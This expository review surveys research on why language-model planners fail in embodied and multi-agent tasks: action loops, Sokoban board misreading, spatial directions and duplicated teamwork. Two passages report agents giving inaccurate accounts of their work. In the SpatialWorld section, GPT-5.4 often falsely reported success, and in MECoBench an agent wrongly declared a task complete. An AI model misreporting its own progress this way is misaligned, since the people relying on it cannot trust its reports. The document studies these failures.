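The larger model had a different fault, *greediness*. It settled on the best button it had found so far and stopped looking for better ones. Given 50 presses, it tried an average of only 6.5 of the ten buttons. When the models chose without reasoning first, they tried about a quarter of the buttons. The 27-billion-parameter model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but it still made a greedy choice in 64% of those cases.

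A greedy planner favours an action that worked earlier, which is different from repeating a failed one, although the two can look alike in a log. For example, a robot that found its first two objects in the kitchen might keep returning there without searching the bedroom.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a more direct answer in *DeLoop*, using experiments with Qwen3-8B, which is nearly five times the size of Gumaan's largest model. They studied agents that solve coding puzzles by calling tools, and counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got exactly the same result. At 150 points where Qwen had looped, they rebuilt the prompt in several ways and measured how often the model made the repeated call.

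| What the prompt contains | Makes the call (%) |
|---|---|
| History from before the call was first made | 73.7 |
| Same, plus a note that the call was proposed but not run | 73.9 |
| Same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0 |
| Full history, including the earlier call and its result | 16.5 |
| Full history with the earlier call and its result deleted | 53.3 |

Supplying the call's result made a large difference, while mentioning the call alone made none. This model responds much more to the record's meaning than to its wording. In a similar test, replacing the original record with a one-line statement of the call and its result barely changed the repeat rate (17.6% against 15.3%), so avoiding the exact words would help little.

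The comparison with Gumaan isn't exact, because these calls had worked and returned a result, whereas Gumaan's produced errors. The model also strongly favoured these calls, and a probability of 74% has little room to rise. But the results agree with the games experiment that when the action is the model's own choice, a record of it reduces repetition and deleting the record does harm.

The record makes repeats less likely, but the model still loops, partly because the record's effect fades. Qwen repeated a call only 4.9% of the time immediately after making it, compared with 16.5% at the point where it had actually looped. The small chance of a repeat at each step also adds up over a run. With a 3% chance at each of 12 steps, about 31% of runs would contain at least one repeat. Qwen looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history.

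The figure rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps to save space, because the summaries left out some of the record. Stronger models loop too, but less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of tasks with its full history and 34.3% with summaries. With summaries, it failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of the rest.

### A robot puzzle and false reports

The evidence so far comes from office tools, board games and coding puzzles, but *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) uses a real robot arm and a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle has four joints mounted on a board, two that slide and two that turn, and each can move only when certain others are in the right position. The planner isn't told these dependencies. It chooses a joint, the arm tries to move it, and the planner receives a new observation. It has 20 actions to free the last joint.

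The planner, OpenAI's o1, received colour images, images with depth, or an exact written list of the joints' positions. It solved 80% of the puzzles with each kind of input, but it needed 11 actions to reach that level with colour images and 15 with the written list. This is surprising, because o1 misjudged the result of about 22% of its actions from colour images and only 5% from the list. With ten runs for each kind of input, this difference in the number of actions could easily be chance.

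Zenkri and Brock therefore tested the effect of errors directly in a simulation, with GPT-4o as the planner. After each action, the simulator reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability. With no false reports, GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 puzzles (23.3%). It solved the most when 40% of the reports were false, about 2.85 times as many, or roughly 20 of 30. Success fell again when the share of false reports was higher.

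Loops, meaning sequences of at least three actions that appeared twice in a run, followed the opposite pattern. About 80% of runs contained a loop when all the reports were true, and the figure was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. Zenkri and Brock suggest that a failed attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the planner receives the same positions again and has no new reason to try another joint, whereas a false report gives it a reason to switch.

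This is plausible, and it resembles what happened when Gumaan deleted failures, because a prompt that doesn't change tends to produce the same action. But the link between loops and success is only a correlation ($r = -0.69$), and here too unsuccessful runs have more time to loop. The false reports might also have worked by making the planner's choices more random, in a puzzle small enough for random attempts to succeed fairly often. Comparing GPT-4o with a program that picks joints at random would help settle this. Both models were also out of date by 2026, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge.

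False reports are not a remedy for a working robot, because its planner might then act as if the robot were still holding a cup it had just dropped. Making the model's choices more random is safer but may not help. Qwen3-8B looped in 63.3% of tasks when Chen and colleagues had it sample its answers, up from 57.3% when it always took the most probable token. A harness could also change the prompt truthfully, for example by listing which joints the planner hasn't yet tried in the current position, but Zenkri and Brock didn't test this.

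### Training a model on its own loops

Chen and colleagues tried several fixes that leave the model unchanged, but none removed its tendency to repeat calls. Reminding Qwen3-8B that it was stuck left the loop rate at 58.7%, and penalising repeated tokens raised it to 65.7%. A blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result stopped most repeats from running. However, the model still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and used as many steps.

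The paper's own method, DeLoop, fine-tunes the model with DPO, using training examples from the model's own runs. In one run, the model had to count groups of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. Later in the run, it marked the server. DeLoop pairs these two actions, with the repeated search as the answer to avoid and the marking step as the answer to prefer. In general, the preferred answer is the first later action that isn't a repeat.

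Write $x$ for the history before the repeated action, $y^-$ for that action and $y^+$ for the preferred one. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences from the original count. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability from the repeated action to the preferred one. Nobody has to label the examples or even check whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

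The table gives results on the coding puzzles, with summaries of older steps.

| Model | Loop rate before → after (%) | Success before → after (%) | Steps before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 45.1 → 52.3 | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 37.7 → 44.8 | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Both actions in each pair matter, since training the 8B model only to imitate the preferred ones left the loop rate at 37.7%. Training on random pairs of actions from the model's own runs was much less effective. On a separate set of tasks, one pass through these random pairs lowered the loop rate from 66.1% to 54.8%, but after nine passes it was 69.5%.

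The training removed nearly all of the 8B model's loops but hardly changed its success, presumably because most of the looping runs would have failed anyway. It also made the model give up or finish sooner. At points where the model had previously looped, it ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Ending sooner doesn't explain the whole drop in looping, because repeats also became rarer at each stage of a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, they fell from 22.3% of actions to 4.1%.

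The closest test to robot planning was AlfWorld, the set of household tasks in text. A version of DeLoop trained partly on AlfWorld cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate there from 55.2% to 27.6%, while its success rate rose from 37.3% to 38.1%. Qwen3-32B, trained only on coding puzzles, had a larger gain in success on AlfWorld, from 33.6% to 42.5%, but still looped in 54.5% of tasks.

On a physical robot, DeLoop's rule for choosing examples could discourage reasonable retries. If a gripper misses a cup twice and the camera image looks the same both times, DeLoop would treat the second attempt as an action to avoid. The training already discourages some useful repeats. When an earlier call had returned something different, so that checking again made sense, the 8B model repeated the call 51.7% of the time before training and 36.1% after.

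## Why do planners choose the wrong place or object?

Some of the loops in building navigation began when an agent misjudged where it was. The same kind of mistake can send an agent straight to the wrong place, without any repeated steps in the log. To put an agent on the right square, a planner that works from images must recognise the objects, locate them, predict what each move will do, keep track of the agent's position over several moves, and choose moves that reach the goal. An error in any of these tasks can leave the agent in the wrong place, and its final position rarely shows which error occurred.

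### Five ways to reach the wrong square

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a goal square, and can't pull a box or push one into a wall or another box. On the board below, P is the player, B a box, G the goal and # a wall. Positions are written as (row, column), so the player is at (5, 4) and the box is at (3, 3).

```
     1 2 3 4 5 6
 1   # # # # # #
 2   # . . . . #
 3   # . B G . #
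 4   # . . . . #
 5   # . # P . #
 6   # # # # # #
```

| Step that fails | What the model gets wrong | Moves it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | up, left, left, up, right | The box is on the goal |
| Recognising | Takes the box for the goal and the goal for the box | right, up, up, left | The player stops on the goal at (3, 4) without touching the box |
| Locating | Puts the box and goal one row too high | up, left, left, up, up, right | The player stops at (2, 3), above the box |
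| Predicting a move | Expects to walk through the wall at (5, 3) | left, left, up, up, right | The wall blocks two moves and the player stops at (3, 5) |
| Tracking position | Counts one step left as two | up, left, up, right | The player pushes the box up to (2, 3) |
| Planning | Pushes from the nearest side without looking ahead | up, up, left | The player pushes the box left to (3, 2) |

A tracking or planning mistake can leave a box in a *deadlock*, a position that no later move can repair. If the box is against a wall, for example, the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away, so the box can only slide along the wall and can't reach a goal elsewhere.

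### GridProbe

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, built a benchmark called GridProbe to find out which step fails in a given model. They presented every board twice, once as an image and once as a grid of characters, with otherwise nearly identical prompts. The difference in accuracy is the *visual cost*:

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}} = \text{accuracy from text} - \text{accuracy from images}.$$

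Four short tests, or probes, cover the steps before planning:

- *Recognition*: name what a marked cell contains.
- *Localisation*: give the row and column of the marked cell.
- *Single-step prediction*: give the player's position before and after one move, and say whether the player walks, pushes a box or gets blocked in one of three ways.
- *State tracking*: give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.

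The main task was to solve 225 Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. A model either wrote its whole plan at once or played interactively, choosing up to three moves at a time and then receiving the new board. The table gives percentage results for interactive play and two of the probes. "Labels" means the image had row and column numbers along its edges.

| Model | Locates cell: image / image with labels / text | Predicts one move: image / text | Solves level: image / text | Main limit |
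|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 97.9 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 81.3 / 85.3 | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 99.9 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 87.1 / 84.0 | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 75.4 / 83.3 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 | Perception |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 88.8 / 81.2 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 0.4 / 0.4 | Rules |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 / 82.9 / 24.6 | 20.7 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | Rules |
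| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 28.7 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 30.0 | 0.4 / 5.3 | Rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 / 13.3 / 4.2 | 19.7 / 20.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | Rules |

The first two models predicted moves only on the smaller boards, which may flatter them slightly.

Zhang and colleagues classified each model by whether rules, perception or planning limited it most. They first checked whether it could apply the rules to a text board, because a model that can't would still fail with perfect vision. Three of the five possible outcomes are blocked moves, so a model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 40%. They therefore classified a model as limited by rules if its text score wasn't clearly above 40%. Of the rest, they classified a model as limited by perception if images clearly lowered both its recognition or localisation score and its success in interactive play, and otherwise as limited by planning.

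### Miscounting rows and columns

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model that reasons before it answers, located 83.3% of marked cells from text but only 23.3% from images. With labels on the image, it located 75.4%. The labels don't change the cells, so the model could evidently see the marked cell but had trouble counting the rows and columns. Its errors fit this explanation, since it located 40.4% of cells on 6-by-6 boards but 8.8% on 12-by-12 boards, and 47% of its wrong answers named a cell next to the correct one.

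The miscounting also affected later steps. In 78% of the cases where the model wrongly predicted the result of a move from an image, it had also given the wrong starting position. Many of these answers predicted an ordinary step when a wall or a box was in the way, which is the mistake to expect if the model checked the squares around the wrong starting point.

Stronger models can have the same problem when cells are hard to tell apart. On maze boards with flat colours and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 located 43.3% of cells without labels and 88.8% with them.

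The drop in a model's score when it gets images instead of text can be misleading if the model rarely succeeds. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the drop was 7.6 points when the model wrote whole Sokoban plans, but 37.7 points in an interactive maze game without boxes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that planning failures had hidden the model's trouble with vision. But part of the difference is because the drop can't exceed the text score, and the model solved only 8.9% of Sokoban levels from text when it wrote whole plans. Relative to its text score, the model lost more in Sokoban (85%) than in the maze (45%).

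### Knowing the rules but not finding the squares

Four of the open models scored 20% to 30% on predicting a single move from text, where random guessing would score 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without the board, describing the next two squares in words, such as a box with another box behind it. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct got 98.3% right, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%, so these three could apply the rules. On a full board, they failed to find the two squares from the player's position and the direction of the move. MiniCPM-V 4.6 got only 22.7% right in the test without the board and seemed unable to apply the rules.

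The label "limited by rules" is therefore a little misleading, since most of these models lacked another kind of locating ability. The result also depends on whether a model reasons before answering. Both Instruct models and MiniCPM answered without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B, a related text-only model, scored 85.7% on the same probe with reasoning on and 22.3% with it off.

### Strong models that push boxes into corners

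GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash read the boards well, and replacing the images with text in interactive play made no clear difference to their success. They mostly failed at looking ahead. When GPT-6.1 wrote its whole plan from an image, it solved 78.7% of levels with one box and 45.3% of levels with three. In interactive play, the models saw the board again after at most three moves, so they had little to keep track of. Even so, 131 of their 140 failures across image and text input ended in a deadlock.

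Short-sighted moves do more harm in Sokoban than in most household tasks, because a robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf can usually pick it up again. A model that reads the board well may still misread other images. GPT-6.1 solved 82.0% of planning problems when it received realistic pictures of stacked blocks, and 91.5% when it received the same scenes as text. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all of them either way.

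### Training one step to see what changes

A low localisation score and a low success rate could have separate causes. To test whether one caused the other, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about reading boards, such as what a marked cell contains and where it is. None of the questions involved a move, a rule or a plan. The training changed only the vision module, which turns an image into input for the language model, so any improvement in later steps had to come from better reading of the board.

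| Task | Image, before training (%) | Image, after training (%) | Text, before training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a cell | 23.3 | 90.8 | 83.3 |
| Predicting one move | 50.0 | 89.3 | 81.0 |
| Tracking position | 43.1 | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Solving Sokoban interactively | 5.8 | 20.4 | 32.4 |
| Solving a maze with one plan | 13.8 | 67.1 | 48.9 |

Every step improved, even on the maze, which was not in the training data. This is strong evidence that misreading the board had caused many of the later errors. But about 155 of the 225 interactive Sokoban episodes ended in a deadlock, the same as before, so the model still planned badly even though it now read most boards correctly.

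Training on the same questions helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct little. Afterwards this model, one of those limited by rules, located every cell in the images but predicted only 20.7% of moves correctly and solved 0.4% of levels. The comparison with the first model is imperfect because the researchers trained part of Qwen's language model instead of its vision encoder. They did give Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which rarely solved Sokoban even from text, exactly the same vision training as the first model. The share of cells it located rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, but its interactive success rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%.

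Training the model to solve levels worked less well than training it to read the board. After Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking trained on 8,000 levels with their solutions, its interactive success rate was 5.3% with image input, and its rate with text input fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. It chose more moves per turn than before, and more of its text episodes ended in a deadlock.

The board-reading training made the model worse at other image tasks. Its success rate on images of mazes from another benchmark, drawn in a different style, fell from 49.3% to 17.5%. Its score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell from 73.2% to 56.0%. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about the cause of the errors than as a way to prepare a robot's planner. Adding labels to the images, without the training, raised the model's success rate in interactive Sokoban to 18.7%, nearly as much as the training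 did.

### Directions in a room

A Sokoban image shows the whole board from above. A robot's camera shows only part of a room, and the view changes whenever the robot turns. The planner has to convert a description such as "two metres ahead and one to the right" into a position in the room. If the robot is at $q$ with heading $\theta$, and an object is at $r$ relative to the robot, then the object's position is

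$$p = q + R(\theta)\,r,$$

where $R(\theta)$ rotates $r$ to match the heading.

Suppose the robot stands at (2, 3), measured in metres east and metres north. If it faces north, an object two metres ahead and one to the right is at (3, 5). If the planner uses east as the heading by mistake, it will put the object at (4, 2), more than three metres from its true position, even though both distances are correct.

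Models seem to be worse at directions than at distances. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 by checking whether their answers were consistent. For example, a model that puts a tree east of a car must also put the car west of the tree. GPT-5 did best, but its answers were still inconsistent in 43% of 30,300 tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored below 0.38 on directions, while most scores for distance and size were above 0.5. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, while five people who took a tenth of the tests averaged 0.96.

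The two kinds of score come from different checks with different tolerances, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. A consistency check can also miss errors when wrong answers agree, as when a model wrongly puts the tree east of the car and the car west of the tree. Xu and colleagues also found that models did worse at turning first-person views into a map than at reasoning directly about directions and distances.

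Words such as "left" are also ambiguous because they depend on whose left is meant. *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 328 tasks in simulated homes, shops and offices. In one task, a person asks the robot to "pick up the watermelon on my right". If the two are facing each other, the watermelon is on the robot's left, so the planner needs the speaker's heading as well as the robot's.

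Cheng and colleagues report that models misread phrases such as "to my left" and had trouble getting around furniture. Models also reported objects that didn't exist. When asked to find the electronic devices in a bedroom, Qwen-VL-Max listed a phone that wasn't there and missed the television. The paper doesn't count these errors, but overall scores were low. GPT-4o, the best model, completed 25.0% of the tasks, while people new to the tasks completed 97.3%. On questions about size, position and layout, GPT-4o got 32.7% right and people got 92.3%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but in WatchAct the much newer GPT-5.4 still did worse when a request used the person's point of view.

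### SpatialWorld

*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines navigation with object handling in 760 tasks across eight simulated environments. The tasks include putting salmon in a fridge, walking to a marked house in a city, and abstract games such as three-dimensional mazes. At each step the model received one first-person colour image, with no map, depth measurements or list of objects. The model could take up to $2g + 10$ actions on a task for which a person had needed $g$.

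GPT-5 did best of 15 models, with a success rate of 17.4%, followed by the open model Qwen-3.5 with 14.1%. The average success rate was 50.2% on tasks that only required changing an object, such as switching on a device, but 4.2% on tasks that also required moving around to find the object. These tasks are also longer, so the need to move around may not explain the whole difference. In CoCoBench, where the "find" skill takes an agent straight to an object, models did about as well without images as with them.

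Gao and colleagues inspected 100 failed runs and sorted them into action loops and three other types:

- *Spatial disorientation*: the agent loses track of its position and can't get back to a target.
- *Object hallucination*: the agent tries to act on an object that isn't in view.
- *Premature termination*: the agent ends the task before reaching the goal.

Gao and colleagues don't report how many failures belonged to each type, and one run can contain several. GPT-5, for instance, had to turn off a light after cleaning some dishes. It misjudged the obstacles in front of it, had trouble reaching the switch, and then ended the task too early. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated a phone as picked up when it wasn't, moved on to fetching a mouse, and kept walking into a wall. Gao and colleagues call the phone mistake a hallucination, although the model was wrong about whether the agent was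 holding the phone.

Gao and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on 609 single-agent tasks gives more detailed figures for early stopping. GPT-5 completed 78 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed only 40. Among failures with comparable logs, 32.4% of GPT-5.4's were false reports of success and 48.5% were decisions to give up. GPT-5 more often kept going, and 63.6% of its failures ended at the step limit. In one task, the agent had to walk to a house marked with a red frame. GPT-5.4 stopped after five steps in roughly the right area, while GPT-5 took 14 steps and arrived. Someone who saw only the agent's final position might conclude that GPT-5.4 had picked the wrong house, when it had stopped before reaching the right one.

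Failures in city navigation also vary by model. In one group of tasks in *360CityArena* (2026), poor exploration accounted for 55% of GPT-5's failures and faulty actions for 12%. On tasks that required spatial reasoning, perception errors accounted for as much as 38% of a Gemini model's failures. Telling the agent its current location did not reliably help, and accuracy on questions about where things were relative to each other fell from 48.0% to 32.0%. Coordinates may be less useful on a street than on a labelled grid, because the agent still has to connect them with what the camera shows.

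The newest models navigate better than those in SpatialWorld. According to *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra navigated unfamiliar environments well using images from a single camera, with no map and no navigation training. It chose when to look, how to move and when to stop. But even at its "ultra" reasoning setting, it sometimes failed to carry out a move properly or to check that it had reached the goal.

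### From one agent to a team

A single-agent grid test is relevant to teams because choosing each agent's target takes the same steps. GPT-6.1 located 89.7% of cells from images. If three agents each needed one target and the errors were independent, all three targets would be right about 72% of the time ($0.897^3$). But the errors may well not be independent, since a central planner that miscounts the rows in a shared image could send all three agents one row too far. The same kind of error matters when robots hold a formation, because each position is a pair of coordinates.

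GridProbe's grid test leaves out most of what makes locating things hard for a team. One image shows the whole board, and only the player can move anything. A team's planner receives several partial views facing different directions and has to combine them into one map. Two robots might face each other across a table with two cups on it. If one sends the message "take the left cup", the other may take the wrong one, even if both have located the cups correctly. A teammate may also move a cup after the planner has located it. The test can't measure whether a teammate with a better view would correct a mistake or accept it and pass it on to the rest of the team.

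SpatialWorld has 46 tasks for several agents, and GPT-5 completed 34.8% of them. It completed only 14.9% of the household tasks for one agent, but the tasks are different, so the figures don't show that working in a team helped. Most of the team successes were in hand-designed homes. In homes generated by a program, no model completed more than one of the 17 team tasks (5.9%). Gao and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to share progress and divide roles in these layouts. But GPT-5 also did worse in generated homes when working alone, completing 0.0% of tasks there and 16.1% in the hand-designed homes of AI2-THOR, so poor coordination may not be the main reason.

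## What goes wrong when several agents act together?

In one MECoBench episode, a team had to put a plate, a water glass and a wineglass on the kitchen table. Agent 3 announced that it had found the wineglass in a bedroom cabinet, but it picked up a bowl and put that on the table. Agents 0 and 2 then wrote that Agent 3 already had the wineglass and that they would focus on the other items. All the agents stopped searching, and the episode ended with the wineglass still missing.

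An agent working alone can mistake a bowl for a wineglass, but in a team that mistake can also stop the other agents from finding the right object. Other failures happen only with two or more agents. Two agents may do the same job or reach for the same object, or one may try to pass something to a teammate who is too far away to take it.

### MECoBench's teams

Liu and colleagues published MECoBench in June 2026. It has 96 household tasks, such as loading a dishwasher or setting up a desk, each in two forms, for a total of 192 test cases. In the *parallel* form, agents can go anywhere and the team has 60 steps. In the *sequential* form, agents work in separate zones with handovers between them, and a pair has 80 steps.

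The agents can coordinate in five ways:

- *No messages*: each agent works from its own observations.
- *Broadcast*, the default: every agent may send one message to all the others before acting.
- *Discussion*: the agents speak in turn and can go another round if they haven't agreed.
- *Leader*: the workers report to one agent, which gives everyone an instruction for the next step.
- *Shared memory*: the agents send no messages, but all read and edit the same set of notes.

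The table gives success rates (%) for all 15 models with broadcast messages.

| Model | One agent, parallel | Two agents, parallel | Two agents, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 91.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.4 | 93.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemma4-26B | 76.0 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4 | 93.8 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 77.1 | 57.3 |
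| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3 | 80.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6 | 66.7 | 35.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 67.7 | 59.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 45.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 83.3 | 71.9 | 3.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 59.4 | 71.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

Adding a second agent helped ten models, made no difference to two and hurt three. A model's performance alone poorly predicts its performance in a team. Working alone, InternVL3.5-241B and Gemma4-31B each completed 83.3% of the tasks, but on the sequential tasks InternVL completed 3.1% and Gemma 82.3%.

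With 96 episodes, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between these figures mean little. The paper also gives two results for a pair of Qwen3-VL-32B agents on the parallel tasks, 80.2% in one table and 75.0% in another. Its list of models gives the identifier of GPT-5-mini as "gpt-5.4-mini", so the results labelled GPT-5-mini may come from a newer model.

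### One agent's false belief

The team with the bowl had at least two chances to notice the mistake. The progress list in every prompt should still have shown the wineglass as unfinished. The prompt also includes each agent's last intended action and the action it actually carried out, which should have shown Agent 3 that it had asked for a wineglass but picked up a bowl.

Liu and colleagues attribute the mix-up to the agent, but the harness may have contributed. Its decoding stage is instructed to choose the closest match when unsure instead of returning nothing, so if no wineglass was in view, it could have turned "grab the wineglass" into "grab the bowl".

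A false belief can also stop all work. In another episode, one agent announced that everything was on the bathroom counter and the task was complete, and all the agents then waited until the steps ran out. Such false claims occurred in only 1.0% to 1.5% of episodes, but none of those episodes succeeded. Liu and colleagues describe this as a drop in success of 73.7 percentage points in parallel tasks and 40.9 in sequential ones, but these figures are just the success rates of the episodes without a false claim. Preventing every false claim would raise overall success by at most 1.5 points.

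Agents may believe a teammate's message even when they can see that it is wrong. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid game in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and deliver them to warehouses with limited space for each material. Every agent sees only the squares around it. In one run, an agent carrying four units of sand stood on a warehouse whose display showed no room for sand. A teammate had earlier sent two messages saying there was room. The agent explained the contradiction as "a sync lag", trusted the messages and tried to unload, but the attempt failed and the score didn't change.

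In another run, trusting a teammate was the right choice. An agent with four units of sand could see only one warehouse, which had no room for the sand. A teammate on the far side of the map told it about a second warehouse, and the agent walked there, checked the space and delivered the sand, which raised the team's score from 8 to 12. Unlike the agent in the earlier run, this one had no observation of its own to compare with the message.

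Messages also go out of date. Suppose a report is correct with probability $r$ when a teammate sends it, and the situation changes with probability $c$ in each round. Ignoring changes back, the report is still correct after $d$ rounds with probability

$$r(1-c)^d.$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, this falls to 56% after five rounds. A planner therefore needs the age of each report, which a message such as "there's room for sand at the warehouse" doesn't include.

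Teammates can also correct errors. Liu and colleagues compared MECoBench episodes with similar numbers of wrongly grabbed objects and found that success rates were higher when an agent corrected itself or a teammate, by 2.4 points in parallel tasks and 11.8 points in sequential ones. Across all episodes, those with corrections succeeded less often than the rest, mainly because they contained more mistakes.

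They also claim that a second agent helps most when some of the location hints are false, because the agents can check the hints between them. The evidence for this is weak. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a second agent raised success by 28.8% in relative terms with false hints and 28.6% without them. The 28.6% figure uses the lower of the two results for the pair. The higher result would give a gain of 37.5%, and the claim would be wrong for this model. With false hints, two agents did do better than one for all three models tested, so the team at least wasn't more easily misled than a single agent.

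### Duplicated work

Two agents often choose the same job because the same model is choosing for both. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model picks job $i$. If two agents choose independently in the same situation, they pick the same job with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

If two agents run the same model and choose independently among four equally attractive jobs, they pick the same one 25% of the time. Clashes are more common when the model has a strong preference. If it picks one job 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the two agents clash 52% of the time. Clashes also become more likely as the team grows. With five equally attractive jobs, two agents clash 20% of the time, but in a team of five, at least two agents clash $1 - 5!/5^5 \approx 96\%$ of the time. Real agents see different rooms, which should make their choices less alike.

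In MECoBench, two agents tried to grab the same object in 22.9% of parallel episodes, and the rate reached 57.4% with five Qwen3-VL-32B agents. Episodes with such a clash had a success rate of 71.4%, nine points below the rest. The agent that loses the object wastes its walk there and idles for one step, which seems too little to explain the gap. Large teams and weak models probably produce more clashes and also fail more often for other reasons.

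Messages don't always prevent a clash. In one trace, Agents 1 and 4 both announced that they would take the wine from the coffee table, and then both tried to. In broadcast mode, each agent reads all the new messages before it acts, so each should have known the other's plan. But the messages go out at the same time, and nothing in the prompt determines which agent should give way.

Tang, Allen and colleagues, in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (August 2026), found duplicated work in almost all the failures they examined. Their system pairs each agent's planner with a trained controller. In 96 of the 100 Overcooked failures they examined by hand, the planners had given the two cooks nearly the same instruction. In 3, a controller had failed to follow its instruction. They don't describe the remaining case.

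"Nearly the same" has a precise meaning here. Software turns each instruction into a list of numbers, $u$ or $v$, that represents its meaning, and the two instructions count as near-duplicates if

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} > 0.7.$$

Giving several agents similar instructions can be sensible. A soup needs several onions, so telling both cooks to put an onion in the pot may be the quickest way to make it. Short instructions about the same kitchen may also score as similar even when they describe different jobs.

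The audit also lacks a comparison with successful play. Seeing near-duplicate instructions multiplies the odds that a stretch of play is a failure by

$$\frac{0.96}{P(\text{near-duplicates} \mid \text{success})}.$$

Near-duplicates are a strong warning sign if they appear in 20% of successful stretches, where the factor is 4.8, but almost useless if they appear in 90%, where it is about 1.07. Counting how many of 100 successful stretches contain them would show which is closer to the truth.

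Delay could be another cause. In Overcooked, a new instruction arrived on average 165 game steps after the controller requested one. By then the kitchen may have changed, and both planners may have been responding to its earlier state, for example by sending each cook to fetch the same missing plate. Tang and colleagues also ran a version that pauses the game while the planner generates an instruction. Repeating the audit on that version would show how much delay contributes.

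The audit doesn't identify which planner produced the 100 failures. The paper tested GPT-4o and LLaVA-v1.6-34B, both from 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemma 3 27B, both from early 2025. These models were about one and a half to two and a half years old when the paper came out, so the result of 96 out of 100 may not apply to current models.

### Predicting a teammate

Without messages, an agent must predict what its teammate will do to avoid duplicating work. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 15 multimodal models, all from early 2025 or before, across ten games. In Overcooked, the best of them, OpenAI's o3, predicted the other cook's next action 40.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It averaged 46.6% across all ten games.

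They also scored how well the models played, on a scale where random play gets 0 and near-ideal play gets 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in Overcooked, 17.1. Poor teamwork may not be the only cause of these low scores. The 16.7% for random guessing implies six possible actions, so the models were probably choosing individual moves, which language models do badly even when alone. Over all ten games, o3 averaged 31.4, while 26 human players averaged 62.7.

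Xu and colleagues list neglecting other players as a common failure. For example, in Breakthrough, a two-player board game, models kept advancing their own pieces and missed the weaknesses that lost them the game. They don't report how often this happened. Overlooking an opponent's threat also isn't quite the same as overlooking a teammate's plan, so the Overcooked predictions are more direct evidence about teams.

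### When two agents are slower than one

In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2025) measured how much poor coordination slows agents down. In their household simulator, a robot and a simulated person share tasks such as clearing dishes. They compared one planner working alone, one planner directing both agents, and two separate planners that couldn't send messages. All the planners used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. They then had 129 people control the simulated person, either alone or with the robot controlled by another person or a language model.

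| Team | Steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One planner, one agent | 2,519 | 73 |
| One planner, two agents | 2,298 | 74 |
| Two planners, two agents | 3,295 | 73 |
| One person | 3,047 | 93 |
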